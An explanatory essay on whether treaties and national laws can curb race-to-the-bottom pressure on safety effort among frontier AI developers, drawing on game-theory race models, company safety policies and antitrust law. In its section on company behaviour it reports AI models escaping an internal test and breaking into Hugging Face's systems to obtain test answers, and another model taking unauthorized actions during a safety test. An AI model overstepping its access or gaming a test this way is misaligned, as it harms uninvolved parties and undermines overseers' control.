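# Can International Regulation Offset Race-to-the-Bottom Pressure in Frontier AI?

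## The question and the background it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few developers able to build them. These developers compete for customers, staff and investors, and the countries that host them compete for economic and military advantage. Many people who study this competition fear a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others might, leaving all worse off than if all had kept them. The standard here is safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power a developer spends on making a model safe instead of making it more capable or releasing it sooner. People disagree about whether treaties or national laws can keep safety effort up while the competition continues. The problem is hardest when the competitors are nearly level, nobody can measure precisely who is ahead, and the leading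 models change within months.

### Who builds frontier AI

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of text and other data through a network of numbers, called weights, and adjusting them to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. More compute has generally produced better models, so some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

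Compute is also the main reason so few companies can compete. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The London policy institute Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $527 billion in 2026, and a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could need $100 billion of capital.

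At the end of 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. According to Epoch AI's index of test results, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This lag is a capability gap, meaning how far one developer or country is ahead of another, measured in test scores or in months.

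Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese labs publish the weights of their models and stay close to the frontier despite a shortage of compute. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model without asking the developer. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

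Averages like these hide disagreement about which model is ahead. Developers and outside testers rank models with capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks, and different tests give different orders. When Moonshot announced its open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), from a commentator's newsletter, counts K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The results probably favor K3, since they come from its developer. Even so, winning 19 of 35 tests against GPT-5.6 Sol looks like near-parity, a capability gap so small that a modest cut in safety effort could reverse the order.

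Frontier AI is easier to regulate because so few companies develop it. A rule that bound about ten companies in two countries would cover nearly the whole frontier. But only the US and Chinese governments can bind those companies where they train their models. Other governments have to rely on the leverage their own markets give them.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Race to the bottom" began as a complaint about American company law. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and the chosen state's law then governs what its managers owe its shareholders. States earn fees from incorporations. In 1974 the law professor William Cary described the result as a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead". *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article on competition between states, cites that line as the start of one of the two main camps in the debate.

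Cary argued, roughly, that managers choose the state where a company incorporates, and they like laws that place few limits on them. A state that offers such laws collects the fees, so its neighbours must match it or lose the business. Shareholders are worse off and have little say. Cary proposed federal minimum standards that no state could undercut. A safety floor applies the same idea to AI by setting a minimum level of safety effort that every competitor must meet.

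The other camp sees a race to the top. It argues that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them, so managers who need capital have a reason to pick a state with good law. Some scholars doubt that the states compete much at all. The dispute has continued for half a century, and one lesson for AI is that falling standards do not prove a race to the bottom. A developer that drops a useless test, or a government that repeals a pointless form, lowers a standard without harming anyone. A race to the bottom occurs only when fear of each other leads competitors to cut something they would rather have kept.

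Writers later applied the phrase to labour, environmental and tax rules. A country that fears losing a factory to its neighbour may relax its limits on pollution or working hours, or cut its corporate tax rate, and the neighbour may then do the same. Companies encourage this through regulatory arbitrage, moving activity to wherever the rules are weakest. In all these cases governments lower the standard, but in frontier AI a developer can also lower it by shortening its safety testing, even if no law changes.

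The race to the top also has an AI version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own firm, and he grants in the same passage that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

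### Two races, one of them under a government

Talk of "the AI race" usually runs together a contest between firms and a contest between states. They need different remedies.

OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals under the same government. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the American companies see their position as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Congress could supply that assurance by requiring both to run the same tests, sending in inspectors, and fining whichever company cheats.

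The United States has so far not set a binding minimum standard for its AI firms. In September 2026 the five American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as official self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Because the legal power to impose a minimum standard exists, the lack of one is a political choice.

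No authority can impose rules on states as a government can within its own borders. A treaty binds only the governments that join it, and only while they stay, and Chatham House notes that the United States has recently withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but considers this difficult outside the borders of a sovereign state.

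Rendall and colleagues also question whether the states are racing at all, whereas Chatham House takes it as given that the two powers are competing for a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues find less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In their view, much of the talk of a race comes from American companies with an interest in promoting the idea. They acknowledge that they are describing China's public behaviour, and a secret programme would leave the same public record. If they are right, though, diplomats have an easier job than the word "race" suggests, because preventing a race requires less of the parties than stopping one.

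The two contests affect each other. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Fear of foreign rivals thus becomes a reason not to regulate the race between domestic firms. Some firms also compete across borders. Moonshot and OpenAI can compete for the same customers, and neither the Chinese nor the US government can bind both companies.

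*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) separates these levels in a three-step plan for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capability advances. It was one of several calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies that September. In the first step, a company acts alone by giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Only the third step involves authoritarian governments, and Amodei adds "to the extent this is possible". The US and China agreed to much less that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

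### What "international regulation" covers

"International regulation" suggests a treaty, and a binding treaty is its most demanding form. Governments make promises to each other and enforce them on their own companies, so they need a way to verify that each party is doing what it promised. Chatham House calls enforceable agreements "politically untenable" at present for both China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. It argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it wanted to.

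Governments can also coordinate without a treaty by passing matching national laws. Each country enforces its own law in its own courts and can repeal it without breaking a promise. Amodei's second essay suggests that an American law might include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing. If other democracies copied such a law, the result would in practice be international regulation, but it would not cover China.

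Shared technical standards specify how to carry out a test or what a safety report must contain, so that a result from one laboratory means the same thing in another country, but on their own they don't oblige anyone to comply. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar, although it comes from a single jurisdiction. It explains how a developer can meet its legal duties on transparency, safety and security. Chatham House reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow it, but calls it contested, non-binding and exposed to geopolitical pressure.

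A large market's rules can also bind foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that wants to sell its models in the EU, wherever it trained them. Scholars call the EU's record of setting rules that the rest of the world ends up following the "Brussels effect". Chatham House finds that this effect has "yet to materialize" for AI, because governments that might have copied the Act have taken other approaches. An American developer with European customers must still comply with the Act, even if no other government copies it.

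### The two cases in their shortest form

The case for regulation is that it can make competing developers do more safety work without changing their order in the race. Suppose three developers plan to release new models in January, February and March. If only the January developer adds three months of safety work, it drops from first to last. If a law makes all three add three months, they release in April, May and June, in the same order. Amodei makes this argument for pacing, claiming that coordination would give developers time for safety work without their losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. The argument holds as long as the rule covers every developer close enough to overtake the others.

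Opponents reply that the arithmetic leaves out the difficult parts. First, a rule has to specify whom it covers and how much safety effort is enough, and both require measurement. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they describe existing assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

Regulation also lags behind AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that political institutions move slowly while AI advances quickly. In four years, he writes, models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU spent years negotiating its AI Act, and at that pace a law drafted for one generation of models can easily take effect when a later one is already in use.

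A further objection is regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company is currently winning it and asks why the industry should police itself. A leading company has obvious reasons to favor a rule that preserves its lead. Officials are also poorly placed to resist industry influence because, according to Chatham House, they depend largely on what developers choose to report about their own models. The institute puts the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at $175 million in 2025, up by more than half in four years.

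Finally, rivals abroad can ignore a rule that does not bind them. If American law slowed American developers by six months and Chinese developers carried on, a four-month American lead would become a two-month Chinese one, and a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month. Because most Chinese labs publish their weights, users everywhere could download the unregulated alternative. This objection applies only to rules that leave China out. A treaty that included China would answer it, but two governments that distrust each other would probably take longer to agree on a text than one legislature would take to pass a law.

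## How competition between developers lowers safety effort

Careful development is slow. To find out whether a new model could help someone break into a bank, a developer has to write tests, run them, fix the problems they reveal and run them again. The engineers and chips used for this could otherwise be used to build a better model. The OpenAI paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) warns that a company may never recover the cost of this work through higher sales or avoided lawsuits.

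The delay matters because coming second is often much worse than coming first. Askell and colleagues give the usual reasons: the first company can keep its methods secret, its customers find it expensive to switch later, and it gets scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. They also acknowledge that the advantage may be weak, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in other industries they often do better. If that holds for AI, companies have less reason to cut safety work. But even if the race has no end point, a developer that only wants to stay ahead from one model to the next has the same reason to hurry, especially when its rivals are close behind.

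The developer also pays for only part of the damage when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The models were trying to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face had to find and contain the intrusion, although it had no part in the experiment. In a large enough disaster, the developer would pay for an even smaller share of the damage, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

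### A two-firm example

Suppose firms A and B are nearly level and compete for a market worth 100. If both test carefully, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If only one cuts corners, its chance rises to 80%. Cutting corners also makes an accident more likely, and an accident could drive away customers or get the whole industry banned. Suppose this added risk costs each firm 20 on average if either or both cut corners. These invented numbers give the following payoffs.

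| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by cutting corners and 50 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 30 by doing the same and 0 by being careful. So A cuts corners whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way about A. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 30 each when they could have had 50 each, and neither has improved its chance of winning. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because A still gains 10 by cutting corners even if it is certain that B will be careful.

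If an accident costs 35 instead of 20, a firm that cuts corners alone gets 45, which is less than the 50 it would get if both firms stayed careful. But a firm that stays careful while the other cuts corners gets −15, and it would get 15 by cutting corners too. Each firm now does best by doing whatever the other does, so being careful is the better bet for A only if it is more than about 86% sure that B will be careful.

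Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same switch in a fuller model. Two firms push a technology forward until they decide to stop, and the danger depends on how far the leader has gone. When the danger is low compared with the profit from continuing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the technology goes too far, but if detection is slow enough, they may never stop. Faster detection can even do harm for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

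So it matters which of the two games the developers are in. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Taken at face value, their answers describe the second game, in which an agreement could hold without punishments as long as each side could see that the other was keeping it. But these statements don't commit either developer to pausing, and a single serious competitor that believes it is in the first game is enough to make the others race again.

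### Whether more competitors make it worse

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between any number of firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone, including the firms that lost. In their model, when the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

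They also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. When there are more firms than that, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors teach, Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. On this account, executives who warn of disaster while spending billions to reach AGI first may be sincere.

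The effect of extra resources on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because each developer can do more safety work. A government that restricted computing power in such a market could therefore raise the risk.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. Both models therefore imply that a second competitor increases the danger, but they disagree about the effect of adding more. They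 also differ in what firms can choose, and it is unclear which is closer to the real industry.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, supports the later model and separates two reasons to hurry. A lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and it also hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to lower the cumulative hazard, roughly the chance of catastrophe added up over the months, before a lab accepted it. Three labs deciding together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Each lab deciding alone would require 0.083, about 33 times as much, and the hope of taking the prize accounts for 0.075 of that. In the same calculation, two competing labs put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows. The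 probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. Gan acknowledges that the large role of the prize therefore comes mostly from these assumptions. It also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and coordinating, but removing it when labs already count all the danger they create closes only 39%. The effect of adding labs is also less clear if each new lab brings its own danger. Each lab may then race no harder than before, although total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

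### Why drug makers don't race to the bottom

Like AI developers, drug companies earn more by reaching the market first and sell products that can kill people. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market make them bear much more of the cost of their failures. Regulators can punish them, injured patients can sue them, and customers who lose confidence buy something else.

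In the two-firm example, suppose an accident also costs outsiders 100 on average, and a court makes whichever firm cut corners pay, splitting the bill if both did. A firm that cuts corners alone now gets 60 − 100 = −40, when it could have had 50 by being careful. If both cut corners, each gets 30 − 50 = −20, when either could have had 0 by being careful. Being careful is now the best choice whatever the other firm does. The firms still compete just as hard for the market, but no longer by skipping tests.

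Askell and colleagues call this the most plausible explanation but don't test it, and they leave open the possibility that something else about the drug industry discourages corner-cutting. They give good reasons to think the same pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either, because nobody can fully explain a neural network's behavior. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to pin on one company. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge that they mostly lack, and a company that dislikes a country's rules can move. Hardly any law dealt with AI specifically when they wrote this in 2019. There are more laws now, but it is still hard to judge a model's safety from outside.

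### How the companies have behaved

Some of the clearest evidence that companies feel competitive pressure is in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the tests and safeguards that its models need. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic similarly said that it might lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate protection, because its own model would then add little to the risk.

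This is how firm A reasons once B has cut corners: the danger exists anyway, so A's caution mostly puts A at a disadvantage. The argument has some merit, and outsiders can hold a developer to it if the developer states it openly. But if every developer reserves the same right, the least careful of them can set the standard for all. The clauses are evidence that the companies expected this pressure, but they don't show that the companies gave in to it.

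Some former employees think developers did give in to competitive pressure. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". A few months later, another safety researcher left the company and warned that even if one lab wanted to act responsibly, others could "cut corners to catch up". Felstead (2026) quotes both in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff, but these two had seen its decisions from the inside.

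In the summer of 2026, the two leading American developers each paused some training, which neither firm in the table would do. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

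These decisions fit the account by Askell and colleagues fairly well, but they are hard to reconcile with the crude version of the theory, in which competition pushes safety effort towards zero. The accidents were public, other companies were among the victims, and both developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, so a company that caused another accident would have suffered much of the damage itself. Neither company can have lost much ground to the other by pausing, because the pauses covered only part of the training, lasted weeks, and came close together. OpenAI had a successor to the shelved model on the market by mid-November.

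A pause is also consistent with the milder claim that competition makes a developer put less effort into safety than it would if its rivals were bound too. OpenAI paused for two weeks, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have paused for longer if Anthropic and Google had been required to stop as well.

### Whether competition can raise standards instead

Nolan's account of the pauses partly supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

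Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, agrees that competition sometimes helps. When users get upset about an untrustworthy model, its developer rushes to fix it, and rivals have to find a fix too. But this pressure doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. As an example, Adler notes that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He welcomed the pauses of 2026 as a first step and told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

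Adler's argument is stronger. A race to the top works on qualities that customers and recruits can see. Customers will notice if a coding assistant lies about having run the tests, but hardly any would notice if the developer dropped a week of checks on whether the model helps people make a biological weapon. Seventeen months is also a long time in an industry where the best Chinese models trail the American ones by about seven months. A slow adopter can release several generations of models before it catches up with good practice.

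### Why the companies can't settle it among themselves

By autumn 2026, the heads of most leading American developers had said they wanted a way to slow down together. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic on June 4 became the first of these developers to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

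On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the main developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed it by the next day, Nolan reported. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support after Amodei argued for pacing in September.

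If AI companies all want to slow down, they could in principle agree to do so. Some critics suspect that they really want protection from new competitors. But even sincere companies would have trouble keeping such an agreement. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge fails because every company would gain by speeding up again from the agreed pace.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that rivals slow down a little if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, and speed up if the prize is smaller. In Gan's main case, rivals hardly react to a small act of restraint, and even a larger one achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

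Fudenberg and Koh's September paper describes when two profit-seeking firms could restrain themselves without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. If it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, either can happen. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and firms are more patient.

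A firm gains more by breaking the agreement when it can develop a model secretly, because it can build a lead before its rival can respond. Frontier developers do keep some models internal. For example, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Industries have sometimes policed themselves successfully, and Askell and colleagues compare two attempts. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and has a good reputation. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has a worse one. A likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose real penalties, while the chemical programme had no such backing.

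The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like the chemical programme. Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. The audits it calls for may still reduce risk by making the companies do more safety work. But each company still gains just as much from speeding up, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

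### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to slow down may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some of these outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Felstead considers a scheme in which developers warn each other when a model fails a safety threshold and all stop until they have dealt with the risk. This might be the most useful safety measure available, but it is easy to describe as a restriction on output, like an agreement among car makers to build fewer cars. The Act exists partly to prevent such restrictions.

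Felstead thinks that most safety agreements would probably survive in court. But companies can't be sure beforehand, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a responsible project that comes close to AGI first. Askell and colleagues cite that promise as a way out of the race, but if OpenAI worked out the details with a rival, the result might count as an illegal agreement.

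Congress could fix this without weakening antitrust law as a whole. An existing statute treats joint research projects more leniently but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Another model is the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out, although this puts the burden on them.

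On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives against discussing a joint pause. A law requiring a slowdown would avoid this problem because companies could comply without making an agreement with their rivals.

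## What a small or uncertain capability gap does to the race

The two firms in the earlier example were level, so they had equal reason to cut corners. In reality, one developer is usually a few weeks or months ahead, and nobody knows precisely how far, because tests give conflicting results and companies keep some of the best AI systems in-house. Several researchers have modeled mathematically how the size of a lead, and competitors' uncertainty about it, affect safety effort. A close race is more dangerous in some of these models and less dangerous in others, mainly because they make different assumptions about how a race ends.

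### How a lead pays for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simplest model of an AI race, and later models build on it. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so taking fewer precautions raises the score, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

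Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams both know how large the capability gap is. The laggard can win only by choosing a safety level more than the gap below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety level s, winning is worth at most s − gap to the laggard. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − gap, which simplifies to s ≤ gap ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = gap ÷ e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

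With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The laggard could win by dropping its safety level to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by staying behind. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader can go no higher than s = 0.2 without being undercut, and the risk rises to 80%. With a gap of 0.5 or more there is no risk. In an exact tie, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

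That last result shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that even the smallest lead wins everything. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers. A leader can give up some of its lead to improve safety, but it has less to give up when a rival is close. This also helps explain why extra teams are dangerous. If teams' capabilities are drawn uniformly at random from some range, the average gap between the top two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

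In this formula, halving enmity (e) has the same effect on the leader's safety level as doubling its lead. A government can't easily change how close the competitors are, but it may be able to make losing less painful, for example by arranging for the loser to share in the benefits.

### When the laggard is the greater danger

In that model the laggard never wins and matters only because it might overtake the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives the laggard a larger role. Two states compete over many rounds, and each state's knowledge of the technology advances by chance through three levels. In every round a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 the technology is safe. Before that, any deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly, or cause a disaster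 that hurts both states.

In one example, deploying the most powerful AI a state can build carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying AI one level below that carries a 1% risk. A lagging state at level 1 has to accept the 11% risk to compete now. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy level 1 AI at a 1% risk. If the lagging state is desperate enough to deploy early, both states are safer after it has caught up.

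The laggard is that desperate only if it badly wants not to lose and its basic version has a decent chance of winning. If either condition fails, the laggard holds back for now, and the danger grows as it draws level, much as Armstrong and colleagues would expect. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Someone far behind gives up, someone level with the leader won't risk getting caught cheating, and the runner to worry about is the one who can still win, but only by taking a short cut.

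The two models give different results for two reasons. First, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins, so a trailing team can do harm only by forcing the leader to hurry. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state can deploy and win while it is behind, so its own recklessness is also dangerous. Second, Armstrong's teams each make a single decision, while Stafford's states can wait. Waiting makes the technology safer, so evenly matched rivals can each gain from it.

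Frontier AI resembles the second model in that a developer that is behind can release an AI model whenever it likes. But Stafford and colleagues assume that a state which catches up also learns how to use the technology more safely. A developer that caught up by copying a rival's outputs or stealing its weights might gain the capability without learning to use it more safely. In that case, closing the gap would bring little of the benefit they describe.

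It is also unclear whether China is a desperate laggard. Its average lag of seven months suggests that it could still win. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China shows little sign of trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, it may also lack the enmity of a desperate laggard. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries might reduce the risk by helping a desperate laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further away, but they are wary of both ideas and think reducing enmity may work better.

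In their model, safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, when one state is behind, both hold back from deploying their most powerful version if doing so carries a risk above about 20%. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard holds back. Below 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely because both states would stop holding back. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and so do small ones when states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

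### What rivals know about each other

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know how large the capability gap is. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know, and find that more information can raise the danger. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | High enmity (e = 1) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5) |
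|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low. The stronger team wins, so the winner is likely to have cut corners only if both teams are weak. When the teams know both capabilities, they cut corners whenever those capabilities are close, even if both teams are strong. Revealing the rival's capability raises the risk slightly when enmity is high and lowers it slightly when enmity is lower. In this example, most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own capability, and no policy could stop a developer from testing its own AI models.

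*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. The state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 62% at 5 and 88% at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chances of winning by more.

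Luck also affects whether information makes the race safer. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they discover that they are close. In an example with high enmity, the second effect is stronger only when decisiveness, the degree to which capability rather than luck determines the winner, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65% of the time. In less decisive races, both sides are safer if they know their relative capabilities.

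Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. In the same period, the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a small lead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no race followed. Argentina and Brazil, which were known to be far behind the nuclear powers, chose not to race.

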